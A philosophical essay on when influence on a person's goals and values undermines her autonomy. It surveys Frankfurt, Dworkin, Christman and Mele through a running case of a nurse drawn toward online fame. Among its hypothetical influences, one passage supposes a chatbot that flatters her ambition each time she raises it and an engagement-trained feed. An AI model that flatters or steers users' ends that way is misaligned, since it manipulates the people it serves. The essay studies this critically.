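# Undue influence on people's ends as a threat to autonomy

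## What ends are and why influence on them is a problem for autonomy

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by goals and values that are one's own. The familiar threats to it, such as robbery, fraud and religious bans, act on people who already know what they want. Other threats concern the wants themselves. Parents, teachers, friends, employers, advertisers and now software all help shape what people care about, and some of that shaping seems to leave a person living by somebody else's aims. Undue influence on ends is influence that makes a person's goals and values less their own. (The legal doctrine of the same name, under which courts can set aside contracts, gifts and wills, deals mainly with transactions.) Hardly any philosophers deny that undue influence on ends exists, and brainwashing is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about where it begins, because other people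 help shape everyone's ends.

### Ends, means and desires

An end is something a person wants or values for its own sake, or a goal that organises many of their other choices. A means is something they want because it serves an end. One thing can be both. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* gives the example of a person who wants to own a dog for its own sake but may also want it as a means to company.

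Suppose a nurse, Mara, comes to want to leave nursing and build an online following. If she wants the following because she thinks it would pay better than shifts on the ward, it is a means. She will drop the plan if a friend shows her that most people who try it earn very little, and she will have corrected a belief without changing her ends. But if the news about pay disappoints her and she carries on, because she wants a large audience that knows her name and already arranges her days around getting one, the following is an end. This test is rough, since people often cannot tell which case describes them, and a means can become an end over a few years. The distinction still matters for what counts as evidence of influence on ends. An influence that changes only Mara's estimate of online earnings, her mood, or what she watches one evening has not yet changed her ends.

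"Desire" is a much broader term than "end." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives examples ranging from craving gin to having world conquest as one's goal, and philosophers disagree about whether these are the same state of mind. A passing craving is a desire but not an end. Valuing something means regarding it as worth wanting, which is different from wanting it. Mara may crave another hour of scrolling and think the hour a waste. Her valuing something is also different from its having value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) discusses intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake, and people can make ends of things that have none. Whether Mara's end is her own is therefore a separate question from whether it is good, since a silly ambition can be entirely hers and somebody else could implant a noble one.

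### Being the author of one's life

Immanuel Kant used "autonomy" for the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. Personal autonomy is a different, more modest idea. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), describes it as a trait people can show in any part of their lives, including parts that raise no moral question. He distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic, from freedom, which is roughly the ability to act on one's desires without constraint.

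The best-known account of personal autonomy comes from Joseph Raz's book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz wrote that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life", only part because nobody determines the whole of it. As Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Raz applied the idea primarily to a life and how it came about, so what the life might have been matters as well as what it is. Two versions of Mara could film in the same spare room for the same number of followers, and one could be living more autonomously because of how she got there. Raz set three conditions for such a life: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He illustrated the second with two people who have little authorship of their lives: a man stuck in a pit, who has only trivial choices, and a hunted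 woman, who can think only of staying alive.

Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity requires that a person's beliefs, values, motivations and reasons be their own, and "not the product of external manipulative or distorting influences". Agency requires that the person can act on them, with meaningful options to choose from. If Mara's hospital bans its nurses from posting online, it limits her agency but doesn't change her ambitions. If someone persistently influences her until she wants an audience, her authenticity is in doubt, even though she has the same options as before. Prunkl drew the distinction because policy documents on AI all invoke autonomy but call for quite different things. Protecting voters from online manipulation, for example, requires different measures from giving passengers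 control over a driverless car. Under authenticity she lists manipulation, deception, and adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to whatever options they happen to have. Under agency she lists lost opportunities (such as when a biased algorithm keeps patients from health care), surveillance, paternalism, and the decline of people's ability to decide for themselves.

Undue influence on ends falls under authenticity, which is broader because Prunkl's definition also covers beliefs. The definition counts motives as one's own when they are free of distorting influences, but it doesn't specify which influences distort. Prunkl acknowledges that protecting authenticity requires first deciding when external influence is permissible.

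### Changing what people can do and changing what they want

Philosophers usually sort influence into coercion, rational persuasion and manipulation. Coercion works by threat. In one of Raz's examples, someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he does as they wish. Rational persuasion offers reasons and leaves the other person to weigh them. Manipulation works by trickery, hidden steering or pressure. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include guilt trips, sulking, stoking a fear, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's. Some influence fits none of these categories. A candidate who dresses well for an interview isn't giving much of a reason to hire him, but few people would call this manipulation.

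A second division cuts across these labels. In *Freedom and Indoctrination*, the philosopher Michael Garnett distinguishes two broad ways of getting a person to do something. An option-oriented approach changes her options, while a preference-oriented approach changes what he calls her motivational elements, which are her preferences, desires, values and habits of responding to reasons. Raz placed manipulation in the second group. Unlike coercion, he wrote, it leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preference, or adopts goals". Neither approach is always wrong, since most offers change options innocently and a good argument may change a preference without making anyone worse off.

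The two can also overlap. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) give the example of an employer who wants unpaid overtime. He may threaten to sack an employee who refuses. Her wish to keep the job is genuine, but the threat restricts what she can do about it. Or he may lie that the company will fail without the extra hours, giving her a false belief. In a subtler version, he keeps asking. The employee thinks other jobs are scarce and comes to embrace the practice to make the burden bearable, so her poor options change what she wants.

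Changing someone's ends affects more of her behaviour than changing her options on one occasion. Garnett compares a parent who makes a child put her shoes on with a parent who instils in her an aversion to throwing food. The second parent governs the child's behaviour for years rather than for a moment. Ends have unusually broad effects of this kind. Christman notes that a smoker can be autonomous in general and still be helpless about cigarettes. It is harder to treat a doubtful end as a similarly isolated problem when that end determines where a person works and how she spends her evenings.

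Influence on a person's ends is also harder to detect than coercion. A coerced person knows that she would rather be doing something else, but a person with a new end tends to assess her life by that end and may look back on the change with gratitude. Suppose that somebody has installed in Mara the desire for a following. She compares cameras, saves six months' pay, learns to edit, turns down a bad sponsorship contract and keeps up her nursing registration in case it all fails. Each decision is informed, voluntary and sensible given what she wants, and someone who checked them one at a time for force or fraud would find none. Yet the whole sequence serves an end that another person gave her. Robert Noggle, in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation* (2005), draws a comparison with a state, which can fall to an invader or to a usurper who takes power from inside. Mara's case may resemble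 usurpation, because her good judgement is intact but now serves the new end.

### Why nobody chooses their first motives

The fact that a person chose an end does not settle whether it is her own, because people choose on the basis of what they already care about. Suppose Mara chose to seek a following because she wanted recognition. She may have chosen to want recognition too, by deciding in her twenties to stop being so modest. But she made that decision because she envied a sister who got all the attention, and she did not choose the envy.

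The point generalises into a regress. Strawson (1994) gives the standard version in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. To make a reasoned choice about how to be, a person must already have principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals. To be truly responsible for the outcome, she must be responsible for P1, and so must have chosen P1. That choice required earlier principles, P2, and so on without end. No one can complete an infinite series of choices, so no one is the ultimate source of how they are. Adding chance does not help, since a random event in the brain is no more a person's doing than her upbringing is.

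Garnett derives the unchosen starting point from a premise he calls No Radical Choice, which says that a free choice must depend at least partly on a motive the chooser already has. The premise is hard to reject, because a choice with no connection to anything Mara had ever wanted would look more like a spasm than an exercise of freedom. If the premise is true, every motive she has came either from forces outside her choices or from choices that drew on earlier motives. Since she has made only finitely many choices, her motives must trace back to some she did not choose.

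Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, turns the regress into a dilemma about new values. If a new value follows from a person's old ones, she has only worked out what she was already committed to. If it does not follow, it seems to be something that happened to her. Callard's solution is aspiration, in which a person works towards a value she does not yet fully understand, in a hobby, a religion or a career, guided by the person she is trying to become. Parents, teachers and lovers normally assist this work without replacing it. This is a persuasive account of how someone can contribute to acquiring an end, even with a great deal of outside help. However, it does not show that she chooses her starting point, because something must first draw her towards one life rather than another.

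Strawson aimed the regress at a very strong kind of moral responsibility, one that would make it intelligible for eternal punishment to be just. Critics dispute it even there. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, replies that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand that responsible people create themselves. Autonomy requires less. Christman holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy, the minimal status that lets a person speak for herself, must count most adults as having it. All of those adults started from motives they did not choose, so an unchosen starting point cannot disqualify anyone from basic autonomy.

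Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), describe incompatibilists who hold that any motive loses its authority if events beyond the person's control determined it. On this view, mind control is only a vivid example of a condition everyone is in if determinism is true. A serious drawback is that its supporters have no way, on grounds of autonomy, to prefer a friend's good advice to an implant, and that preference is what needs explaining. Buss and Westlund start from the observation that nobody governs herself free of outside influence, and ask which influences undermine self-government and which merely play a part in it.

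Influence alone cannot be what threatens autonomy. Joel Feinberg, whom Rubel and colleagues quote, pointed out that no one selects their country, language or traditions. Nor can the problem simply be that the influence is deliberate. Carers and teachers deliberately shape children's motives without their consent, and Garnett calls it an intolerable result if a theory implies that all of them undermine everyone's freedom. He develops a theory of subjection to "foreign wills" to avoid that result. Other philosophers look instead to the person's own attitude. Harry Frankfurt, for example, asks whether she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. Any such test has to distinguish due from undue influence, even though all the influences come from outside the person.

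Mara's case is useful for trying out the tests because she could arrive at the same end by very different routes. A friend might argue over several weeks that she explains medicine better than anyone on the ward and is wasted there, while Mara objects, checks and finally agrees. Her hospital might close, with no other nursing job in reach, and she might grow to love the one opening left to her. She might post a clip for fun and find a year later that she cares about the follower count instead of whatever she first enjoyed. A feed that its designers trained to keep her watching might show her, night after night, nurses who quit and are glad they did. A chatbot might praise the idea each time she raises it after a late shift. Somebody might put a device in her brain while she sleeps that makes her wake up wanting an audience. Almost everyone will accept the friend's influence and condemn the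 device, even though the friend and whoever fitted the device both intended her to leave nursing. The hospital could have closed without anyone intending that.

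## When an end counts as a person's own

The simplest way to tell whether Mara's wish for an audience is her own would be to ask whether she approves of having it. Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on this idea in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke or go for a run. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or be rid of, another desire.

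A person with a second-order desire wants to have a certain desire, but may not want to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to take it. For Frankfurt, the important second-order desires are what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

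### Approving of one's own desires

Frankfurt's main example is three addicts with the same physical dependence. The first hates his craving, fights it and always loses. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. He may plan cleverly to get it, but he never considers whether he wants to want it. The third is delighted to be an addict, and would try to revive the craving if it weakened. According to Frankfurt, the first addict can truthfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, because he has sided with his wish to abstain. The third cannot say this, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to win. His will is still not free, since the craving would win whatever he thought of it.

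The same test applies to ends as well as cravings. Mara's ambition is hers if she wants it to guide her working life, but not if she is editing clips at midnight and wishing she cared about something else. Philosophers call this approval endorsement. The test is appealing largely because it doesn't require people to create themselves, which would be impossible. By this test, Mara's friend doesn't harm her autonomy by arguing her into a new ambition, provided she approves of the ambition she ends up with.

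But Mara's approval is just another desire, and it is unclear where its authority comes from. If she has to approve of the approval too, the series never ends. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends it, because someone who backs a desire without reservation has no further question to settle. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that stopping there is arbitrary unless the person has a reason to stop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt then explained that a commitment is decisive when the person sees no reason to go on deliberating. She may be mistaken, but so may anyone who finishes deliberating. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed only to satisfaction with one's motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance".

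*Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* separately argues that the approval test should extend to beliefs but does not. It also distinguishes whether a desire is a person's own from whether she would need it in order to be autonomous. For example, the happy addict's craving may be his own in some sense but do nothing to help him govern his life.

Laura Ekstrom proposed coherence instead. On her account, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a preference is a desire that the person holds to be good, and it is her own when it fits with the rest of her character. Michael Bratman similarly gives authority to the long-range plans that organise a person's decisions. Both proposals suit ends better than cravings, and both give Mara's approval a basis other than itself. Suppose the brain device gives her the wish for an audience and changes nothing else, and that she has always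 valued privacy and quiet evenings. The wish conflicts with those values, so it fails the test. If she already wanted recognition, though, the wish would fit with her character and pass, even though the same device had produced it.

### Implanting the approval along with the end

A thorough enough implant passes both tests. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) reproduces a pair of cases that Alfred Mele designed to show this. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger, he tortured animals but had mixed feelings about it, and he deliberately rid himself of his misgivings. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the gentlest people on Earth when she went to bed last night, and her character ruled out even wanting to do anyone serious harm. While she slept, a team of psychologists erased the values that conflicted with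 Chuck's and implanted his. They left her memory alone, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had merely found unpleasant. She thinks the desire over, judges correctly that it fits her values, sees no good reason to refrain if she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon.

Sally approves of her desire and feels no resistance to it. It also coheres with her other values, because the psychologists replaced those too. If they had implanted only the desire to kill and left her kindness in place, she would have been horrified by the urge, and both tests would have classed it as alien. So the more of a person's values someone overwrites, the more likely these tests are to count an implanted desire as the person's own, when a test of ownership ought to become less likely to do so.

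Some of the reaction to Sally may be horror at the murder. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) gives a milder example. Beth is a talented student with friends and hobbies, and her professor wants her to give all her energy to her studies. When persuasion fails, he has neuroscientists secretly brainwash her into caring more about school and less about everything else. Beth is surprised to find she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and stays home. Although this case involves no murder and her grades presumably improve, her new priorities still look more like the professor's than her own.

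Frankfurt did not accept that such cases count against him. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, he supposed that somebody had deliberately made the happy addict an addict, and concluded that this person and the addict might both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compared them to two people who flick separate switches at the same instant, each of whom is fully responsible for the light going on. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) quotes a later passage in which Frankfurt wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way", as long as his attitudes are well integrated. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) cites his similar claim about autonomy, that the origin of the conditions that lead someone to choose makes no difference to how autonomous the choice is.

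A serious argument for this view is that nobody controls where their values ultimately come from. Michael McKenna, who defended Frankfurt's side in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012), has also noted that some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in their priorities that they neither foresaw nor controlled. Yet few people would say that a new father's devotion to his daughter is not really his own.

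Much of this defence is about blame, however. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* argues that how a person acquired her values is largely irrelevant to her moral responsibility. Someone could accept this about Sally and still deny that her murderous values are her own. John Martin Fischer comes close to this position. De Marco and Cyr report that he thinks people who hear these stories are reacting to the victim's loss of autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If Fischer is right, Sally's case is weaker evidence about blame than Mele supposes and better evidence about autonomy.

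### How the end came about

Gerald Dworkin proposed a hierarchy of desires in the 1970s, at about the same time as Frankfurt, but he thought approval was not enough unless it had what he called procedural independence. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he explained procedural independence by distinguishing influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) accordingly groups Dworkin with John Christman and Mele, who focus on procedure, and Frankfurt with Bratman, who focus on the structure of a person's attitudes.

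Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence gives the right answers about Mara. Her friend gave her arguments she could challenge and facts she could check, which if anything sharpened her judgement, whereas the device produced her approval without involving her judgement at all. But these answers are easy only because everybody already knows which of the two influences subverts reflection. It is much less clear what the requirement implies about a recommendation feed or a flattering chatbot. Dworkin identified the task of distinguishing the two kinds of influence but did not complete it.

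Christman tried to complete it by having the person herself judge the process. In his 1991 version, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be uninhibited and free of self-deception. The friend's influence passes this test, since Mara attended to every stage of it and could have told the friend to drop the subject. The device fails the test if Mara, on learning what had happened, would want both the device and the ambition removed.

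One objection, recorded in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people can endorse an end but deplore how they got it. Suppose a pianist's father forced her to practise for four hours a day. She would have resisted the process if she could, and she thinks he behaved terribly, but she loves the piano and has built her life around it. It seems wrong to say that the love is not her own. An opposite objection is that someone might freely choose to give up her autonomy, for instance by joining a group that she knows will do her thinking for her. She does not resist the process, yet the ends she acquires there may not really be hers.

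Christman later revised the test, and the pianist does better under the new version. According to Rubel and colleagues, the revised test is whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected critically on it and on how she came to hold it, over time and in a range of conditions. She feels alienated if she finds that the value cannot fit into any acceptable story of her life. The pianist can fit hers into such a story, one in which her father wronged her. The reflection must also be free of distorting factors.

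Whether Mara's ambition counts as her own depends almost entirely on that last proviso. If the device gave her only the ambition, discovering the scar would probably alienate her from it. If the device also made her pleased with whatever she learned about her past, she would read the surgeon's notes and feel grateful. Christman can plausibly reply that the device has distorted her reflection, but he then has to explain what undistorted reflection would be for a person whose standards of reflection have changed. He can't rely on her old standards, because people who learn better often end up with values they would once have deplored, and the modest young Mara would have objected to wanting recognition however she had come to want it.

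### Bypassing and radical change

Mele's theory, which does not rely on the changed person's verdict, is a bypassing view. On this view, an influence is suspect if it gives someone an attitude without engaging her control over her own mental life. *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco, 2022) describes that control as a set of capacities to assess one's values, endorse them, and sustain or modify them in light of that reflection. The friend's argument engaged Mara's capacities for weeks, whereas the device bypassed them in one night.

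Bypassing cannot be enough on its own, because it happens all the time. Bad digestion or a spike in blood sugar can alter what someone decides without passing through her judgement. In Mele's example, Carl has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. Every day he feels a few resistible urges of medium strength. A manipulator adds about one more a day by flashing subliminal messages at him, and Carl gives in to roughly 5 per cent of these, eating about nine extra snacks in total. De Marco agrees with Mele that Carl is as responsible for those nine as for any he ate in response to ordinary urges.

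Mele's condition for excusing someone is therefore much narrower. According to Mele, a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what he does, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until the manipulation, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do this sort of thing.
2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Shortly before he acted, manipulators suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action now attracts him. He neither agreed to this nor bears any responsibility for it.
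4. Because of the transformation, either he can refrain only by drawing on other values that the manipulation gave him and that are radically unlike his old ones, or his new values leave him unable to refrain at all.

The inability in condition 4 is the kind Martin Luther supposedly had in mind when he said that he could do no other. His reasoning is unimpaired, and he sees so clearly what his values require that he cannot seriously consider acting against them.

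Sally's case can meet all four conditions. In Mele's preferred version the victim had worked hard to become kind, which makes condition 2 easy to satisfy, and after the operation nothing of the old Sally remains that could hold her back. Carl's case fails conditions 1, 3 and 4. His values never ruled out wanting a biscuit, the messages do not transform them, and he keeps his resolution and resists the implanted urge nineteen times out of twenty. In the terms used here, he has acquired a craving that conflicts with an end he keeps, rather than a new end. A sudden and radical change, by contrast, gives the person no opportunity to judge her new values by her earlier ones. By the time Sally knows about her desire to kill, she has lost the values by which she would have condemned it.

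Responsibility for an action differs from ownership of an end, and Mele's condition for the first applies only partly to the second. His 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* asked when a person possesses an attitude autonomously, which is much closer to the question about Mara. De Marco explains that a person fails that earlier test when something compels her to have the attitude, meaning that it bypassed her control, she cannot in practice shed the attitude, and she did not arrange for any of this herself. He adds that failing the test does not settle whether she is responsible for acting on the attitude, because someone can be unable to shed a desire and still be free not to act on it.

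When all four of the later conditions hold, as they do for Sally, it is hard to see how the values behind the action could be the person's own. When they do not all hold, we can conclude very little about whether the values are the person's own. Beth could have wanted to skip a camping trip before the professor intervened, so condition 1 is false of her and Mele's condition does not excuse her. That seems acceptable as a verdict on her responsibility, but it leaves open whether her new ranking of work above friends is hers. Mara's device resembles Beth's brainwashing more than Sally's operation, since nothing in a nurse's values rules out wanting an audience. If Mara films a patient without permission, she can't blame the device. The 1995 test is the better guide to whether the ambition is hers, and it depends on whether she could give the ambition up. If she could lose interest in a month,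 as people do with hobbies, the test would not rule out that the ambition is hers, even though a stranger put it there.

### Ends that seem incompatible with self-government

An end may not be a person's own even if nothing was wrong with how they came to hold it. Imagine a woman who, after years of unhurried thought and with nobody deceiving her, makes another person's will her chief aim. She wants whatever he wants and would be content for him to decide everything. No influence bypassed her judgement, and learning how she came to have this aim would not alienate her from it. It is still odd to say that she governs her own life when her chief aim is for someone else to govern it. Her autonomy is more doubtful still if she learned her standards of judgement in a community that trained women to defer. As Rubel and colleagues point out, people can form even their highest-order preferences in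 oppressive circumstances, in which case consulting those preferences proves little about their autonomy.

Substantive theories of autonomy respond by setting requirements about value itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which nobody can autonomously choose slavery. Susan Wolf requires normative competence, the capacity to tell right from wrong. Knutzen (2020), in *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, defends an account centred on responsiveness to genuine reasons and values. On a theory like that, there would be reason to doubt that Mara's ambition was her own if having an audience were worthless.

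Critics complain that such theories measure people against the theorist's own values. A monk who vows obedience to his abbot has also made another person's will his guide, and he can explain why in detail. Saying that he lacks autonomy looks like disguised disagreement with his religion. The label also has practical consequences, because many people think a decision must be autonomous to be protected from paternalism. If servile people lack autonomy, others gain an excuse to overrule the people the theory was meant to help. Critics also worry that requiring this much moral insight confuses personal autonomy with moral autonomy and sets a standard that few people meet.

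Paul Benson offers a compromise. He requires that a person regard herself as worthy to act, which involves some self-trust and self-respect, but he places no restriction on her ends. Because the monk can meet this requirement and a thoroughly cowed person cannot, his account avoids the most serious part of the objection.

Benson's requirement doesn't help with Mara, though, because a device could install self-respect along with the ambition. Every test of content has the same limitation. Mara's end is to have a large audience that knows her name, whether the friend or the device produced it, so a test of content must pass both influences or fail both. Mele also imagined the reverse operation, in which Chuck receives the values of Sweet Sally and then does charitable deeds he would once have found unthinkable. De Marco and Cyr report that some philosophers think he deserves praise for them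 but that many people will judge that he deserves no credit. If those people are right, being good does not make values any more a person's own. Content may still affect how autonomous a life is overall, but only a test that looks at history can distinguish the friend's influence from the device's.

### Values acquired in childhood

Childhood is the most obvious difficulty for historical tests. Parents teach toddlers to share by praising them, repeating the lesson and sometimes taking away a toy, long before toddlers can assess the merits of sharing. If an end is not a person's own when she acquired it in a way that did not engage her capacity to assess it, then everyone's earliest ends fail the test, and perhaps any later ends that grew out of them do too.

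Mele avoids this result by requiring only that a person's past not be of a certain kind. He was led to this by imagining a woman, Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with beliefs, desires and values, and a robust ability to shed any of them. If such a being is possible, Mele thinks her values could be her own from the first moment, although she did nothing to acquire them. Toddlers resemble Athena in that nobody had to erase established values to give them the ones they receive. They lack her ability to shed values, but most develop a version of it later. Suppose Mara's parents brought her up to be modest. She never assessed modesty as a child, but in her twenties she assessed it and gave it up, and it is hard to see what more we could require of her upbringing.

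Philosophers dispute whether a small child's first values need any particular history. McKenna (2021), in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, combines Mele's historical requirement for adults with a non-historical theory for toddlers. He argues that a child's first values are dumb luck, because all their possible sources are beyond her control. On his view their content matters instead, since some values are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. Mele disagrees. In his example, manipulators replace the values of a nice little boy called Mickey with those of a little rascal overnight, and the next morning Mickey gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him, even though Mickey was not yet responsible for any of the values he lost. His reason is that Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions and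 adjusted his behaviour, so he had some small control over what he cared about. That seems right, and it suggests that even a young child has something of his own that manipulators can override.

Mele's negative requirement is harder to defend when the interference begins early enough. De Marco and Cyr discuss a case from Gideon Yaffe in which someone confines a person to a dark room from a very early age, to make him docile and disinclined to overthrow a particular monarch. The prisoner never had long-standing values that could be overwritten, so Mele's four conditions do not apply to him, yet his docility is a very clear example of somebody else's end. To explain what is wrong, a defender of a bypassing view has to consider the capacities he would otherwise have developed as well as those he had at the time. Mara's parents left her able to reconsider modesty at twenty-five, whereas the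 jailer is trying to make sure that his prisoner never reconsiders anything. Most disputes about where education turns into indoctrination involve much closer cases than this.

### Change by small steps

Slow change is a problem for Mele's condition even when the victim is an adult with settled values. Suppose that whoever fitted Mara's device sets it to work over three years. Each night it makes her care very slightly more about an audience and very slightly less about her patients. No single night changes her more than a subliminal message changes Carl. By the end, she wants exactly what the fast version would have made her want overnight. But condition 3 requires very recent manipulation and a sudden transformation, and her transformation was gradual.

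Mele's conditions are jointly sufficient for a lack of responsibility, so when a case does not meet them, the question stays open. He is therefore not committed to saying that the slow device leaves Mara's autonomy intact. De Marco notes that Mele thinks the conditions would still be sufficient without condition 2. But most real changes in people's ends are gradual, and a test that leaves all of those cases open is not much use for judging them.

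De Marco considers a man whom weak influences have affected throughout his life. If each influence is mild and resistible and leaves him able to drop the attitude it produced, De Marco doubts that the man lacks responsibility for what he does. Such influences may be no different from the marketing and product design that people meet every day. He admits that judgements about such cases are shaky, since nobody can describe a lifetime of small influences in enough detail to be confident about their combined effect. For single influences that fall between the mild and the radical, he suggests a sliding scale, on which a person is less responsible the more severe the change is and the more it reduces her capacity and opportunity to evaluate it. A sliding scale suits autonomy at least as well, because autonomy is a matter of degree.

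A scale for single influences does not show how to add them up, though. Even if each of Mara's 1,100 nights makes a difference too small to matter, all of them together may still make one that matters. The relevant comparison is between her ends before and after the three years, along with how much her own judgement contributed to the change.

When a person's ends change slowly, the ends she still has are more likely to be able to affect the ones she is acquiring, but slowness doesn't guarantee this. Sally never had a time when she still held her old values and knew about the new ones. Mara has three years. For most of them she still cares a good deal about her patients, and she may notice that she has stopped asking how they are getting on, wonder why, and mind. If she notices and decides that she is ready for something else, her own judgement has played some part in the change. A nurse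 who gradually tires of the wards and grows fonder of writing goes through something similar without any device, and nobody worries about whose ends she has. But if each step is too small to notice, or if the device also dulls any inclination to look back, the extra time doesn't help Mara.

Christman's test suits slow change better than Mele's condition does, because it covers the whole process, however long it took. But the result again depends on who does the reflecting, and after three years the device has largely made the woman who considers whether her ambition belongs in her life story. Her judgment would be more informative if she were told about the device halfway through, while she still cared enough about nursing to mind losing it.

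## What makes an influence undue

Dworkin and Christman left open which influences subvert or distort a person's reflection. The philosophy of manipulation tries to explain what is wrong with flattery, guilt trips and slanted presentation, so it is the natural place to look for a list. Most of it, however, concerns single decisions. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten tactics that a man called Irving might use to get a woman called Tonya to do one thing instead of another. It distinguishes these from "global" manipulation, in which someone reprograms most of a person's mind, as the psychologists do to Sally. Few philosophers have asked how the two are related. Influence on ends often falls between them, because it may use Irving's ordinary tactics for months to change an end that organises a person's whole life.

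### Going around reason

According to one popular view, manipulation either bypasses a person's reasoning or subverts it. On a strict reading, an influence bypasses reasoning only if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation. People tend to imagine that hypnosis and subliminal advertising work this way, though they almost certainly exaggerate what either can do. Mara's device bypasses reasoning in this sense, but none of Irving's tactics does, because Tonya goes on deliberating while he uses them. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, adds the case of a candidate who doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture at rallies to attract religious voters. His plan requires the voters to reason, since they have to infer that he is like them.

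On a looser reading, any influence that does not work by giving reasons is manipulative. This is far too broad. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may teach a smoker nothing new, yet it is not obviously manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, gives the example of a friendly pat on the shoulder that encourages a colleague in a difficult moment. He also points out that "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a taunt, depending on the speaker's tone. Tone influences listeners without giving them reasons, so the looser reading would make all speech manipulative.

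That reading fits ends even less well than decisions. People can usually give some reasons for taking a job, but few of them reasoned their way into loving the sea or their children. A pupil may come to love the cello because his teacher obviously delights in it, and if that made the love somebody else's, hardly anyone would have ends of their own. The main difference between the teacher and whoever fitted Mara's device is that the pupil can still get bored, try football, decide that the practice isn't worth it and stop. With ends, whether an influence leaves someone able to reassess and abandon them seems to matter more than whether it engaged her reasoning at the start.

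The other half of the view, that manipulation subverts reasoning, is hard to reconcile with cases in which the manipulator uses good arguments. Gorin imagines Jacques, who believes that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques thinks them over carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James didn't exploit a bias or cause panic. A critic might reply that Jacques reasoned badly in supposing that a godless life isn't worth living. So Gorin adds a case in which a man spends two months giving a woman true information and sensible advice, purely so that she will believe a huge lie later, but has to leave the country before telling it. He was manipulating her even though she had good reasons for everything she did on his advice.

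Suppose Mara's friend had wanted Mara's job on the ward all along. The friend's arguments were still good, and Mara still spent weeks checking them. She could reasonably feel used when she found out, but it is hard to see why her ambition would be any less her own than if the friend had wanted nothing. An influence can therefore be manipulative without being undue in the sense that concerns autonomy.

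### Hiding the influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that the target isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This would explain why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging is hard to miss, and that the target of a guilt trip usually knows exactly what the other person wants. Some philosophers answer that the manipulator hides his intention, or at least keeps it deniable, but a teenager who nags for a new phone does neither.

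The proposal condemns too much when applied to ends. Mara could not say when she picked up her mother's horror of debt, and most people know as little about where their tastes and loyalties came from. Openness also gives little protection. An app might announce that it counts consecutive days of use to bring people back, and a user who laughed at this might still be planning her holidays around the count a year later.

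Secrecy does matter when it takes away a chance to reconsider. If the designers told Mara that their software kept showing her clips of contented former nurses because those clips kept her watching, she would know that she had seen a lopsided sample, and might wonder how much of her ambition depended on it. So if a hidden influence hasn't changed a person's standards, we can ask, much as Christman would, whether the person would keep the end after learning about the influence.

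### Inducing mistakes

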